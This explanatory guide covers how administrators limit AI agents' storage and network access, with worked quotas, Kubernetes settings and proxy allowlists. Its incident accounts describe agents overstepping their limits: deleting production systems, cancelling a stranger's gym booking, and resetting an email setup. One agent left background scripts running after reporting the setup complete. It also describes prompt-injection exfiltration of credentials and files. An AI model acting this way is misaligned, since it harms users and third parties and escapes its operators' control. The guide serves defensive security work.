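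The two accounts agree about access more than the tone of the reply suggests. According to The Stack, Amazon said the engineer was using a role "with broader permissions than expected". The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that the AI tools reportedly had an operator's permissions and that nobody had to review their changes. Amazon's wording implies that the role had more permissions than the job needed, but does not show which ones were unnecessary.

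The gym case, which ABC News in Australia reported on 10 August 2026, was much smaller. A man named Andrew asked his agent, built with OpenClaw and running on Claude, to book him into a popular class. According to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, the gym's booking system checked whether users were entitled to make a reservation or join a waitlist, but not whether the bookings they cancelled were their own. The agent cancelled the booking of the person at the top of the waitlist, which moved Andrew from fourth place to third.

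Andrew told the agent to undo the change, but it could not, because the system correctly blocked it from adding someone else to the list. The stranger would have had to rejoin at the back. The agent had also booked classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew's task required only permission to make and cancel his own bookings within the gym's limits, but the flaws gave his agent more access than that.

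Reports differ on the order of events. According to The Next Web, the agent removed the stranger before Andrew asked about moving up, while Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) puts the removal after his request. The security researcher Florian Roth argued that if Andrew asked first, he bears more of the responsibility, because the gym offered no legitimate way to jump the queue.

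The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) treated the case as an example of specification gaming, but its notice is based on the ABC's report. The booking-software company has not confirmed what happened, telling the ABC that it does not discuss specific security matters. The case is less certain than the Replit and PocketOS incidents, in which the companies responsible for the systems acknowledged the deletions.

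### AI failures or access-control failures?

Amazon argued that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool, or with a person making changes by hand. Gizmodo reported that the company also called it a "coincidence that AI tools were involved". One way to test this argument is to ask separately whether the harm would have happened if the agent had held only the access it needed, and whether it would have happened if a careful employee had held the same access as the agent.

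| Case | Same agent, only the access it needed | Same access, a careful employee |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | The agent could have deleted only test data | Very unlikely to delete anything during a freeze |
| PocketOS | Railway would have refused the deletion | Likely to check which volume it was first |
| AWS | The agent probably could not have deleted the environment | Uncertain, since the details of the task are not public |
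| Gym | The booking system would have refused the cancellation | Unlikely to look for the flaw, or to use it |

The answers are judgements, especially in the last column, but they suggest that most of these incidents needed both a bad choice by an agent and access that let the choice take effect, which makes them failures of both access control and AI.

Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the same environment, but that doesn't mean a person was as likely to do it. An engineer might hold such a role for years without deleting a working system to fix a fault, while an agent might do so much sooner. Abdelwahab gives reasons to expect this difference. An agent works from its interpretation of a task, which can drift, and it may not recognize that a business depends on a production volume. It also tends to carry on after a mistake and may make things worse, whereas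 a person who notices one usually stops and asks for help.

Both companies had reasons to tell the story as they did. Amazon sells Kiro, so it benefits if people blame the way someone set up the access. Railway, which sells hosting and issued the token, benefits if people focus on the agent's behaviour. Railway's account is more convincing, partly because it also admits faults in its own product.

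Amazon's remedy also suggests that the problem went beyond one role's settings. Among other safeguards, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for access to production (live) systems. If the settings were the only problem, correcting them would have been enough. Peer review also guards against bad decisions by whoever holds the access. The Stack points out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access for agents.

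The access-control explanation is usually more useful to administrators, because they cannot retrain the model but can remove a permission and test that the system refuses the request. The gym case is an exception because the flaw was in someone else's system. Andrew could not have fixed it, but he could have given his agent a tool that only made bookings and no other way to send requests to the gym.

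These cases cannot show what share of agent failures involve excess access, because news outlets report deleted databases but probably not an agent that wrongly approves an invoice using only the permissions it needs.

### The expected cost of excess access

An administrator can estimate the cost of excess access in the same way as for the credit-note permission, by multiplying the chance of an error by the damage. All the figures here are invented. Suppose the company runs the invoice agent only on working nights, 250 times a year, and that it deletes the wrong files in 1 run out of 5,000. The chance of getting through one run safely is 4,999/5,000, so the chance of at least one wrong deletion in a year is

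1 − (4,999/5,000)^250 ≈ 4.9%.

If the agent can write to the whole finance share, where the finance department keeps its files, a wrong deletion costs $400,000 and the expected loss is about $19,500 a year. Limiting its write access to its own workspace reduces the cost of a wrong deletion to $500 and the expected loss to about $24 a year.

Nobody would know the error rate this precisely, so it helps to try others.

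| Wrong deletions | Chance of at least one in a year | Expected loss with the whole finance share | Expected loss with its own workspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run in 500 | 39% | $157,500 | $197 |
| 1 run in 5,000 | 4.9% | $19,500 | $24 |
| 1 run in 50,000 | 0.5% | $2,000 | $2.50 |

In every row, the expected loss is 800 times as high with broad access, because $400,000 is 800 times $500. A better model can also reduce the expected loss, but to match the $24 expected with narrower access, an agent with access to the whole share would have to make a wrong deletion only about once in four million runs.

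Maintaining narrow permissions also takes staff time. If that time cost $2,000 a year, the permissions would be well worth it at one error in 5,000 runs but would only break even at one in 50,000. For an agent that very rarely errs and can do only modest damage, they may not be worth the cost on these grounds alone.

The average combines about 19 years out of 20 in which the company loses nothing with one in which it loses $400,000. Over ten years, the chance of at least one wrong deletion is about 39%. A company that could not survive a $400,000 loss should be willing to pay much more than $19,500 a year to avoid it.

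The damage figure depends on how much data the company can recover. PocketOS first seemed to have lost three months of data, but the loss was far smaller after Railway restored the data. A company with backups the agent cannot delete could reasonably use a figure lower than $400,000. The calculation also assumes at most one costly deletion a year, because the company would stop the agent and fix the problem after the first.

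This method works best for the agent's own mistakes, which it treats as independent from one run to the next. Attacks are not independent, since an attacker who finds wording that misleads the agent can put it in every invoice. Someone who steals a credential will look for the most valuable thing it opens, and attackers have more reason to target an agent with broad access. Excess access can therefore raise the chance of harm from attacks as well as the damage, and a fixed error rate would understate the expected harm.

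### The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey

Teleport's *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026) gives some evidence of how often excess access leads to trouble in practice, which a few incidents and an invented calculation cannot show. Among organisations whose AI systems were over-privileged, 76% had an incident, compared with 17% of those whose AI systems had least-privileged access. Teleport, which sells access-control software, calls this its most important finding.

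In a survey for Teleport, 70% of respondents said they gave AI systems more access than a person doing the same job would get, including 19% who said they gave significantly more. A market-research firm conducted the survey in December 2025 by telephoning 205 people responsible for the security of their organisations' computer infrastructure. The organisations came from seven industries and had from 500 to more than 10,000 employees.

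Teleport describes the over-privileged group as having more access than needed, but this question compares an AI system's access with a person's. It does not quite measure least privilege, because the person may also have more access than the job needs. If the invented company gave its invoice agent the same role as an accounts clerk, it could truthfully answer that the agent had no more access than a person, even though the agent could still change suppliers' bank details.

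Teleport's headline incident rates of 76% and 17% appear to include suspected incidents as well as confirmed ones. Across the whole survey, 35% of organisations reported a confirmed AI-related incident and another 24% suspected one without proof, a total of 59%. Teleport does not give the size of its two access groups or state whether their rates include suspicions. But if 70% of organisations had the 76% rate and the other 30% had the 17% rate, the overall rate would be about 58%, close to the total for confirmed and suspected incidents.

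The least-privileged group appears to have contained only about 60 organisations, so the 17% would represent roughly ten of them. If those 60 were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be between about 10% and 28%. Even 28% is far below 76%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

A real gap could still have causes other than access. Organisations that use AI heavily may give it more access and also have more incidents because it does more. Suppose, with invented figures, that 85% of heavy users and 10% of light users have incidents, regardless of the access they grant. If heavy users made up 88% of the over-privileged group and 9% of the other, the groups' incident rates would be about 76% and 17%, even though access had no effect.

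A hidden difference like heavy use would need to be at least about 4.5 times as common in the over-privileged group to explain the whole gap. This makes the finding hard to dismiss completely, but a smaller imbalance could still account for much of it.

Teleport itself offers this kind of explanation for financial services, which had the highest incident rate, at 84%. It suggests that the industry is probably further ahead in adopting AI, not inherently less secure. Organisations that were confident in their AI deployment had a rate of 72%, against 33% for those that were neutral or not confident. The confidence itself probably didn't cause the incidents. It is more likely that confident organisations use AI more, or differ in some other way. The same could be true of organisations that give AI more access.

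Incidents may also affect the answers about access. An organisation that investigates an incident may discover that its AI system had too much access, while one with no incident may not check, which would widen the gap. Or an organisation may tighten access after an incident and then describe itself as least-privileged, which would narrow the gap. Each respondent answered the questions about access and incidents at the same time, so the survey cannot establish which came first. A security manager who already worries about an AI system's access may also be quicker to suspect that system when something breaks.

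Teleport's survey only compared organisations that already differed in the access they gave AI systems, so it cannot show that broader access causes more incidents. Teleport nevertheless makes causal claims in its publicity. It said in a press release (Teleport, 2026) that over-privileged AI systems "drive" higher incident rates, and on a later page that applying least-privileged access "decreases incident rates by 4.5x". To measure the effect, researchers could give similar agents the same work, randomly assign them broad or narrow permissions, and count the incidents in each group.

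## Deciding how much storage an agent gets and what it may do there

Storage is one of the easier kinds of access to narrow, because an administrator can usually list the folders a task involves before the agent runs. It helps to decide, in order, what the agent must read, what it must write, what must be kept after the run, and what it must never change. Quotas come last, because a folder the agent can only read doesn't need one.

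### Laying out the agent's storage

The invoice agent must read tonight's 3,000 scans but doesn't need to change them, so the administrator can mount the scans' folder read-only. Mounting makes a disk or folder appear at a chosen place among the files a program can see. If the mount is read-only, the operating system blocks any attempt to change, rename or delete the files there, even if the agent's account would otherwise have permission.

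Many organisations run agents in containers, isolated environments that share the host machine's operating system but have their own view of its files. A chapter on container storage from the publisher Manning describes two settings for making storage read-only, readOnly and recursiveReadOnly. The second matters if someone has mounted another disk in a subfolder, because readOnly alone may leave that disk writable.

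The agent's instructions and settings should be read-only too. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues set up six agents built with OpenClaw, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail. The agents could rewrite any file in their workspaces, including their own operating instructions, which the model received at every turn. An attacker who gets one sentence into those instructions can influence every later run.

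The invoice agent needs to write working copies of the scans, the data it extracts from them and the nightly report. The copies and extracted data are useless by morning, so they belong in a temporary workspace that starts empty and disappears after the run. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers on groups of machines, provides such a workspace, called emptyDir. It runs containers in pods, which are groups of one or more containers that work together. According to Kubernetes, all the containers in a pod can read and write the same emptyDir, and the system permanently deletes its contents when the pod is removed from the machine for any reason.

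Files in an emptyDir survive when a container restarts within the same pod, as the Manning chapter points out. Restarting the agent each night in a pod that runs for weeks therefore never clears its workspace. Starting a new pod every night does, so text a supplier planted in Monday's working files is gone on Tuesday and copies of bank details do not accumulate.

The report has to outlast the run, so it goes on a persistent volume. Kubernetes' *Volumes* page distinguishes volumes that the system creates and deletes with the pod from those that connect the pod to storage elsewhere. Anything on a persistent volume stays until someone removes it, so the administrator should put a file there only if somebody will need it later.

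### Writing without deleting

The agent should be able to add tonight's report but not alter last week's, which is hard to enforce with ordinary file permissions. On Linux, the right to delete a file depends on the permissions of the folder that contains it, so an account that can create files in a folder can normally delete files there too. An account that can write to a file can also erase its contents.

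The simplest way around this is to give the agent a tool that saves each report under a new, dated name and cannot replace or delete existing reports. The tool runs under its own account, and the agent's account has no write access to the reports folder. After each batch, the agent can use the same tool to save a short list of the invoices it has finished.

Another option is an object store, which keeps whole files as named objects and receives them through web requests. Amazon's S3, for example, has separate permissions for storing an object and deleting one. But storing a new object under an existing name replaces the old one, so an agent without delete permission can still destroy a report unless the store keeps earlier versions.

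Withholding one way to delete can also lead an agent to use a worse one. In an experiment by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher who did not own the agent asked it to delete an email containing a made-up password. The agent had no tool for deleting a single message, but it had unrestricted use of the command line. After the researcher pressed it and approved the step, the agent reset its entire local email set-up. It lost access to its mail, and its owner had to reinstall the set-up. The email was still on the provider's server. An administrator who refuses delete permission should check whether the agent could get the same effect another way, such as with commands that move, overwrite, reset or format.

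### Working out the size

Two formulas give a starting point:

temporary quota = peak working data × safety margin

persistent quota = output per run × runs kept

In the invented example, a batch of 500 scans takes 1 GB and the data extracted from it takes another 2 GB, so the peak is 3 GB. The administrator doubles that to set a temporary quota of 6 GB. Thirty reports of 50 MB take 1.5 GB, which the administrator rounds up to a persistent quota of 2 GB. That is enough for 40 reports, so if the job that removes old reports fails, staff have ten nights to notice before the quota fills.

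The 3 GB peak depends on the agent clearing its workspace after each batch. If it kept everything, six batches would take 18 GB. Suppose a fault in the clean-up leaves 1.4 GB behind each time. The third batch reaches 5.8 GB and just fits, but the fourth starts with 4.2 GB already in use and runs out of room 60% of the way through. A 50 GB quota would have hidden the fault. An administrator who is asked to raise the quota should first check for leftover files like these.

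A twofold margin covers a night when every scan and its extracted data are twice the usual size. This margin is a judgement, and a few weeks of measured peaks would be a better guide. Getting it somewhat wrong is much less serious than granting a right the agent doesn't need, since too large a quota wastes some disk and lets a runaway job grow for longer.

Logs need a separate allowance, in a store that the agent cannot write to. The program that runs the agent records each tool call and, under its own identity, sends the record to a log server. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents' long chains of reasoning and the material they read can make logs very large. An agent stuck in a loop also produces more log entries, so the log server needs its own limit and an alarm.

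| Storage | What the agent may do | Size limit | Who clears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tonight's scans | Read | None needed | Accounts staff, under their own rules |
| Instructions and settings | Read | None needed | Nobody |
| Workspace | Read, create, change, delete | 6 GB | Kubernetes, after each run |
| Reports | Add new ones through a tool | 2 GB | A separate job that keeps the latest 30 |
| Logs | Nothing | Set on the log server | The security team |

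### What researchers have measured

Published measurements of agents' resource use cover memory in more detail than disk. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the coding agent Claude Code 144 times on software-engineering tasks, using one of two models each time. They gave each run its own container with no resource limits and recorded processor and memory use once a second.

The agent program took about 185 MB of memory. The tools it started, such as test suites, pushed the total to between 500 MB and 2 GB, usually for only a second or two. In the most extreme run, memory use averaged 264 MB and peaked at 4,060 MB, 15.4 times the average. Peak memory use varied 20-fold between tasks. In three runs of the same task, the agent took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and produced a different solution each time.

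These results are a good reason to size by the peak instead of the average, and to measure each kind of task separately. They don't show whether two is the right margin for disk, because Zheng and colleagues did not measure disk use during the runs. The operating system takes memory back when a tool finishes, but files stay until something deletes them, so disk use is more likely to climb through a run than to spike and fall as memory does.

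The study does give sizes for container images, the software packages that containers start from. They ranged from 2.9 GB to 17.3 GB, with a median of 3.5 GB. Those images held whole software projects, so an invoice agent might need less. But if its image were the median size, the agent's software would take up more room than its working data.

Shapira and colleagues tried to exhaust agents' storage but reported few figures. Each agent had a 20 GB volume. A researcher asked two agents belonging to someone else to remember all their conversations, and each created a file that grew with every exchange. The researcher then sent a series of emails with attachments of about 10 MB. The mail server stopped working after ten emails, and the agents had not told their owner about the growing storage use.

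The paper does not give the size of the memory files. Ten attachments come to about 100 MB, or 0.5% of a 20 GB volume, so the agents' own disks were probably far from full when the mail server failed. A quota on the agent's disk would not have prevented the failure. The administrator also has to limit the other places an agent can fill or let outsiders fill, such as a mailbox or a shared drive.

In another test, a researcher asked an agent to keep a time stamp in a file up to date and to watch the file for changes. The agent started two background scripts with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. Such scripts can keep writing long after people have forgotten the request. Ending the pod after each run stops the scripts and clears their files. The experiments were meant to find possible failures, so they don't show how common those failures are.

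### How systems enforce a storage limit

A file system can enforce a quota itself. According to Oracle's *Setting Quota Limits*, an administrator using XFS, a Linux file system, can limit the disk space or the number of files for a user, a group or a project. Red Hat's *XFS Quota Management* explains that a project quota applies to one folder and everything in it. The administrator could therefore give the workspace 6 GB and the reports folder 2 GB even if both were on the same disk. Limiting the number of files helps because millions of tiny files can make a disk unusable even when most of its space is free.

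XFS has a soft limit, which triggers a notification when passed, and a hard limit, which stops the program from creating files or taking more space. For the invoice agent's workspace, the administrator might set a soft limit of 4 GB and a hard limit of 6 GB. Use normally peaks at 3 GB a night, so a notification means something has changed, but the job can still finish. If use stays above the soft limit beyond a grace period, Linux quota systems normally start refusing writes there too.

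None of this restrains an agent with administrator rights on the machine, since it can change the quota. Some of the agents in *Agents of Chaos* had these rights.

Linux can cap a container's memory through a feature called control groups, but it has no such control for disk usage, according to *KEP-361*, Kubernetes' design document for storage limits. Kubernetes instead measures how much temporary storage a pod has used and evicts the pod (shuts it down) if it is over the limit.

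A pod's workspace volume can have its own storage limit, but it also counts towards the pod's overall limit, which is the sum of its containers' limits. If the invoice agent's workspace has a limit of 6 GB and its only container has a limit of 4 GB, Kubernetes will evict the pod at 4 GB. The container's logs count towards the overall limit too, so the container's limit should be a little above 6 GB, perhaps 7 GB. In an example from Kubernetes (2022), the workspace limit is the lower one. The pod may use 12 GiB in total (a GiB is about 7% larger than a GB), but the system evicts it if its workspace passes 5 GiB.

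Kubernetes' *Local ephemeral storage* describes several other traps:

- An administrator can set a storage quota for a namespace, which is a named group of pods, but it has no effect on temporary storage unless the pods specify limits of their own.
- The suffix "M" means megabytes, but a small "m" means thousandths, so a limit of "400m" is 0.4 bytes.
- If the workspace is in memory, which makes it faster, its contents count as memory use. The invoice agent would then need up to 6 GB of extra memory.
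- Kubernetes normally finds out how much a pod has used by scanning its folders at intervals. A fast writer can pass the limit between scans, and the scan misses deleted files that a program still has open. XFS-style project quotas count those files correctly, but Kubernetes uses them only for monitoring, and the feature is off by default.

Object-store policies mostly control who may read, store or delete objects, and many stores have no setting that caps total size. For the invoice agent, the tool that saves reports can limit storage instead by refusing any file above, say, 100 MB. Many stores can also delete objects automatically after a set number of days. A 30-day rule keeps about 30 nightly reports, but if the agent doesn't run for a month, the rule deletes them all.

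### What happens when the space runs out

When a write would exceed a hard file-system quota, it fails, the model receives the error message, and the agent can carry on. The agent may sensibly delete some of its temporary files, but it may also look for other things to delete, which is a good reason to allow deletion only inside the workspace.

An eviction ends the run. Kubernetes deletes the workspace, and the model loses the text of everything it has done unless the program has saved it elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues point out that restarting an agent is more disruptive than restarting most cloud software, partly because the new run may take a completely different route. If the invoice agent has saved its list of finished invoices after each batch, an eviction during the fourth batch means it loses one batch of work instead of four.

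Zheng and colleagues propose slowing or freezing an agent's tools when resources run short, and telling the agent so that it can try something smaller. They tested part of this by replaying the recorded memory use of three runs that together needed about 1,233 MB when only 1,100 MB was available. Linux killed one of the three processes without the controls, but all three finished when the controls were on. The replay involved no live agents, so it did not test whether an agent would respond sensibly to such a message. The prototype mainly controls memory and processor time, not disk.

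An agent that fills a shared disk can bring down other workloads on the same machine. According to Kubernetes' *Node-pressure Eviction*, the system starts freeing space by default when less than 10% of a machine's main disk is free. It first removes dead containers and unused images, and if that is not enough, it evicts pods. It starts with pods using more than they requested, lowest priority first. A low-priority pod slightly over its request may therefore be evicted before the high-priority agent that filled the disk.

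That 10% is a hard threshold, so the evicted pods get no time to finish writing. An administrator can add a soft threshold, which triggers evictions only if the shortage lasts for a set period. Kubernetes checks both every ten seconds by default. On a 100 GB disk, a program that writes 200 MB a second would take 50 seconds to fill the last 10%, but one that writes 2 GB a second would take five and could fill the disk between checks. Changing the defaults is also risky, because if an administrator sets a new threshold for memory alone, the disk thresholds drop to zero unless another setting keeps them.

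Pods can fill a machine's disk even when each stays within its storage limit, because Kubernetes decides where to place pods by adding up the storage they request, not their limits. Suppose a machine has 50 GB for temporary storage, and each copy of the invoice agent requests 3 GB and has a limit of 6 GB. Sixteen copies fit, because they request 48 GB, but their limits add up to 96 GB. If the administrator raises the request to 6 GB, only eight copies fit, and they can all reach their limits without filling the disk. The administrator has to choose between paying for space that usually sits empty and accepting that Kubernetes will occasionally evict a pod.

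### Versions, snapshots and backups

Read-only mounts protect files that the agent never needs to change. For files that it does change, the company needs a way to recover from a bad edit.

Versioning keeps the earlier copy whenever a program replaces or deletes a file. This makes a single mistake easy to undo, but the old copies take up space. If the invoice agent got stuck and saved its 50 MB report 100 times under the same name, the store would hold 5 GB. Permission to remove old versions should be separate from permission to write new ones, and the agent should have only the latter.

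A snapshot records the state of a whole volume at one moment. It is quick to make and takes little space at first, because the system stores only what changes afterwards. But snapshots are often kept on the same storage system as the original, and someone who can delete the volume may be able to delete them too. A backup is a separate copy, ideally kept in another place and under another account. The PocketOS deletion shows why that separation matters, because it also made the company's recent backups look unavailable.

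The backup system should have permission to read the agent's reports and collect them itself, so that the agent needs no permission on the backups. If the agent sends its own backups, it needs a credential for the backup store. An attacker could steal that credential or use hidden instructions to make the agent misuse it. The administrator should also make sure that no token on the agent's machine gives access to the backup account.

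The company has to keep backups for longer than it might take to notice a problem. Suppose an agent allowed to correct purchase orders damages some on the 2nd of the month, and the accounts team discovers this on the 31st. If the company kept only the last seven daily backups, they would all contain the damaged orders by then. It would need to have kept at least a month of copies and practised restoring them.

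The Australian Signals Directorate wants organisations to put reversibility ahead of efficiency when they deploy agents. For storage, this means keeping backups, which is fairly cheap because disk space usually costs much less than reconstructing lost records. But backups cannot undo a leak. If the invoice agent sends a supplier's bank details to the wrong person, restoring the file does not help. The only protection is to have limited what the agent could read and where it could send data.

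### The patching agent

The Australian Signals Directorate's hypothetical patching agent is a harder case for these rules. Because it could write almost anywhere on the company's devices, an insider could get it to delete the firewall logs during a routine update.

This agent must be able to read the patches and a list of the software on each device, and to write to the programs it updates. The updated programs must be kept after the run, and so must the previous versions, in case a patch fails. The agent must never alter logs, backups or its own instructions. The task doesn't require write access to the firewall logs, so under these rules the agent would not have it, and the insider's request would fail.

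The sizing formulas also apply here. For example, if a 1 GB patch unpacks to 3 GB, peak use is 4 GB and the temporary quota is 8 GB. Keeping the last two versions of a 3 GB program would take another 6 GB.

Deciding the agent's rights is harder. Installing a patch replaces old files, so the agent needs delete permission as well as write permission. Some patches also require administrator rights on the device, and an account with those rights can override file permissions, make a read-only folder writable and change quotas. An agent with such an account can easily bypass the rules above.

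The company can keep administrator rights away from the agent by giving them to a separate update service that installs only packages with a valid signature from the software's maker. The agent can ask the service only to install a named package, not to delete logs. The service then needs careful protection, but it runs fixed code that someone can inspect.

Each device should also send its log entries to a separate server as soon as it creates them. If something deletes the logs on the device, the company loses only the entries not yet sent. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends isolating agents so that they have no write access to logs, and requiring a person to approve any request to delete logs. Companies need to remove old logs before they fill the disk, but the logging system can do this by age without involving the agent.

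An agent that lacks permission to delete logs might still destroy them by filling the disk. Some logging systems discard their oldest entries when space runs out, and others stop recording. An insider could exploit this by asking the agent to download a huge file "for the next update". Limiting the agent's downloads with a quota or keeping the logs on a separate volume prevents this. A faulty patch could also stop the logging program, so the log server should raise an alarm when a device that normally sends entries stops sending them.

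## Deciding which networks an agent may reach

Because backups cannot undo a leak, an administrator has to decide which network addresses the agent may contact before it runs.

### Inbound, internal and outbound access

Inbound access lets other machines open connections to the agent. An agent that answers employees' questions in a chat window needs some. The invoice agent needs none, because a scheduler starts it each night, so the administrator can refuse every incoming connection. Hostile text can still reach the agent in the scans, because they arrive as replies to its own requests, and a firewall that blocks incoming connections lets those replies through.

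Internal access lets the agent reach other machines on the company's network, such as the accounting system, and outbound access lets it reach the internet. Both produce egress, or traffic that leaves the environment where the agent runs.

Outbound access determines whether data can leave the company. Suppose a hidden instruction gets the invoice agent to read suppliers' bank details. The details have then moved only from the accounting system to the agent, and an attacker gets them only if the agent, or something that reads its output, sends them on. If the attacker cannot read anything at the permitted destinations, the attack fails even though the model followed the instruction.

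Training a model to resist malicious instructions helps, but not enough to replace limits on network access. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts on one benchmark, but in 5–6% of cases when they could adapt over 100 attempts. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving the coding agent Claude Code an ordinary-looking prompt that included a request to send cloud credentials to an outside address. The agent complied in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, the model's defences had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's file access and outbound network access would have prevented this.

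### What a network rule can specify

The safest starting point is to refuse every connection and then add the few destinations the task needs to an allowlist. A list of forbidden destinations would not work, because an attacker can register a new web address in minutes.

A rule names at least a host, the machine or service the agent connects to. Administrators often cover several hosts at once with wildcards, which are easy to misread. In the coding agent Codex, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the pattern "*.example.com" covers api.example.com but not example.com itself, and a lone asterisk covers every public host that no other rule denies.

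A rule can also name a port, a number that identifies one service on a host. Encrypted web traffic normally uses port 443. According to Anthropic, a rule in Claude Code's sandbox that names no port allows all ports. A rule meant for a supplier's website may therefore also let the agent reach an administration page on the same machine.

Web requests have a method, such as GET to fetch something, POST to send something or DELETE to remove it. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a setting for the cloud version of Codex that allows only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which normally don't change anything. This blocks ordinary uploads, but the address in a GET request can contain data, so the setting doesn't make an untrusted host safe.

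Finally, a rule can limit the hours when the agent may connect and how much data it may send. Volume limits work well against bulk copying but often miss small thefts. If the invented company has 5,000 suppliers and each one's bank details take 200 bytes, the whole list is 1 MB, half the size of one scanned invoice.

Allowlists also go out of date. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that an incomplete or outdated list can give an agent more access than intended. For example, a company may stop using an online service but leave its address on the list. If the service closes and somebody else registers the address, the agent may send data to the new owner.

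### One request from the agent to the accounting system

Suppose the invoice agent uses its lookup tool to request purchase order 48213. The program that runs the agent's loop first checks the call, including whether the number has the right format. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a design published by the network company Cloudflare, points out that this program can distinguish a read from an update. Network equipment can usually identify only the destination and the type of connection.

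A tool running inside Claude Code's sandbox can reach the network only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that makes connections on the tool's behalf. The sandbox forces all requests through the proxy, including those from any other programs the tool starts, but it does not control which requests are allowed. A program that ignores the proxy settings, as most database drivers do, cannot connect at all.

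The proxy checks the host and port that the tool requests against the allowlist. It can also check the time and count how much data the agent has sent so far that night.

After a host's name passes the allowlist, Claude Code's proxy itself looks up the numeric address for that name. The order matters because a lookup sends a message to another server, so a sandboxed program that could make its own lookups could use them to send out small amounts of data. The proxy then refuses the connection if the name leads only to certain local addresses, such as the machine itself. OpenAI's Codex makes a similar check, but OpenAI warns that it reduces the risk without removing it. A name could lead to a safe address during the check and an unsafe one moments later.

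The proxy can read a request's destination but usually not its contents, because the tool encrypts the request. By default, Claude Code's proxy passes encrypted data through unread. Anthropic warns that the decision to allow a connection then depends on the host name the program supplied, and that hostile code may still be able to reach a host outside the allowlist.

For stronger protection, a company can have the proxy decrypt each request, inspect it and encrypt it again. Rules about HTTP methods and URL paths normally depend on this. However, the proxy then handles all the agent's traffic in readable form, which makes it a valuable target for attackers.

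The accounting system then checks permissions itself, and network rules can't fully make up for broad permissions there. Some systems receive requests to read data and requests to change it at the same address with the same method, so a proxy can separate them only if it can interpret their contents.

The reply returns through the proxy, which can scan it for hidden instructions before the model reads it. Anthropic accepts that such scans are imperfect and cause some delay, but prefers them to checking the logs later. If a hidden instruction has made an agent leak data, the log may contain only a successful, authorised request.

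### Keeping the credential in the proxy

The accounting system requires a credential, which the proxy can add after the request has left the sandbox, so the agent needs only a placeholder. If a hidden instruction makes the agent reveal every secret it can find, the attacker gets the worthless placeholder instead of the credential.

Claude Code can do this for credentials that the administrator lists. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real value only in requests to the hosts named for that credential. It has to decrypt the traffic to do so, and Anthropic still describes that feature as experimental.

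Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a proxy that checks what an agent does with its credential. When Claude Code runs in the cloud, it reaches the code-hosting site GitHub through this proxy, using a limited credential made for that purpose. Before attaching the real GitHub token, the proxy checks, for instance, that the agent is changing only the branch (a separate line of work on the code) assigned to it.

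If the token in the PocketOS incident had been stored only in a proxy outside the agent's reach, the agent could not have found it. A manipulated agent can still misuse a credential through the proxy while it runs, so the token's scope still matters. But the attacker can't copy the credential and use it later from another computer.

Sometimes the agent needs no credential. The cloud version of Codex runs set-up scripts to install the software for the task before it starts the agent. OpenAI makes the secrets configured for the environment available during set-up and removes them before the agent starts.

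### Internal networks and cloud metadata

An agent with no internet access may still be able to reach every server in the company. In the Australian Signals Directorate's support-ticket scenario, the attacker also reached the agents that handled billing and refunds, because the organisation had not separated their environments properly. The Directorate recommends dividing the network into segments, with rules for the traffic between them. The invoice agent's segment needs a route to the accounting interface but not to payroll or the other agents.

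On a cloud server, the administrator also has to block the agent's access to the metadata service. Cloud providers usually run this service, commonly at the address 169.254.169.254, to give a virtual machine information about itself. Its responses can include temporary credentials for the machine's own account, which may have far more access than the agent. Requests to the service never cross the company's outer firewall, so they have to be blocked on the machine, in the sandbox or at the proxy.

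Claude Code's proxy refuses connections to an allowed domain name if the name resolves only to the metadata address. It doesn't apply this check when a program requests the numeric address directly, so access then depends on the allowlist and the user's permission settings. The proxy also skips the check when it sends traffic through a separate corporate proxy, because the corporate proxy looks up the name.

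Codex is stricter than Claude Code about private addresses, which work only inside an organisation's network. Claude Code can connect to a server at a private address if the server's name is on the allowlist. Codex refuses the connection unless the administrator also makes an explicit exception. If the invented company's accounting server had the address 10.0.4.20, Claude Code would need only a rule with the server's name, but Codex would also need a rule for that address.

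### The invoice agent's network rules

Suppose the company keeps its scans in a store that the agent reads over the network, not in a mounted folder. The agent then needs to reach three destinations. The figures in this table are invented.

| Destination | Port | Requests allowed | Most it may send in a night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice store | 443 | GET, for tonight's folder only | 20 MB |
| Accounting interface | 443 | GET for purchase orders, POST to the review queue | 20 MB |
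| Model provider | 443 | POST to the model, using the company's own key | 12 GB |
| Everything else | Any | None | Nothing |

The first three rules apply from 1 a.m. to 4 a.m., so the two-hour job has an extra hour if it runs slowly. The review queue for mismatches is part of the accounting system, so the agent doesn't need access to a fourth destination. The tool that saves reports and the program that sends logs both run outside the sandbox, under their own identities and rules.

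The limits come from the expected traffic. Fetching 3,000 scans takes 3,000 requests of about 2 KB each, or 6 MB, and looking up the purchase orders takes about as much. The model provider receives the scans themselves, which total 6 GB, or 8 GB after the usual way of encoding images for a web request adds a third.

The model provider's rule is therefore much wider than the others, and no sandbox setting can change that while the model runs on someone else's servers. Anthropic points out that the files Claude reads go to the model provider with or without a sandbox, so the company has to decide whether it trusts the provider with its invoices. If the program that runs the loop is outside the sandbox, as it now is in Anthropic's desktop agent Claude Cowork, the administrator can give this rule to that program alone. The rest of the agent's software, inside the sandbox, can then reach only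 two destinations.

### Hosts where anyone can have an account

When a provider's host serves many customers, a rule that names only the host allows requests to any of their accounts. Anthropic learned this from an outside report about Claude Cowork. The agent needed to reach Anthropic's own service, so the allowlist included it. But the service also accepted file uploads, and a hidden instruction could make the agent send a user's files to someone else's account. The proxy would allow the upload because the destination was on the list.

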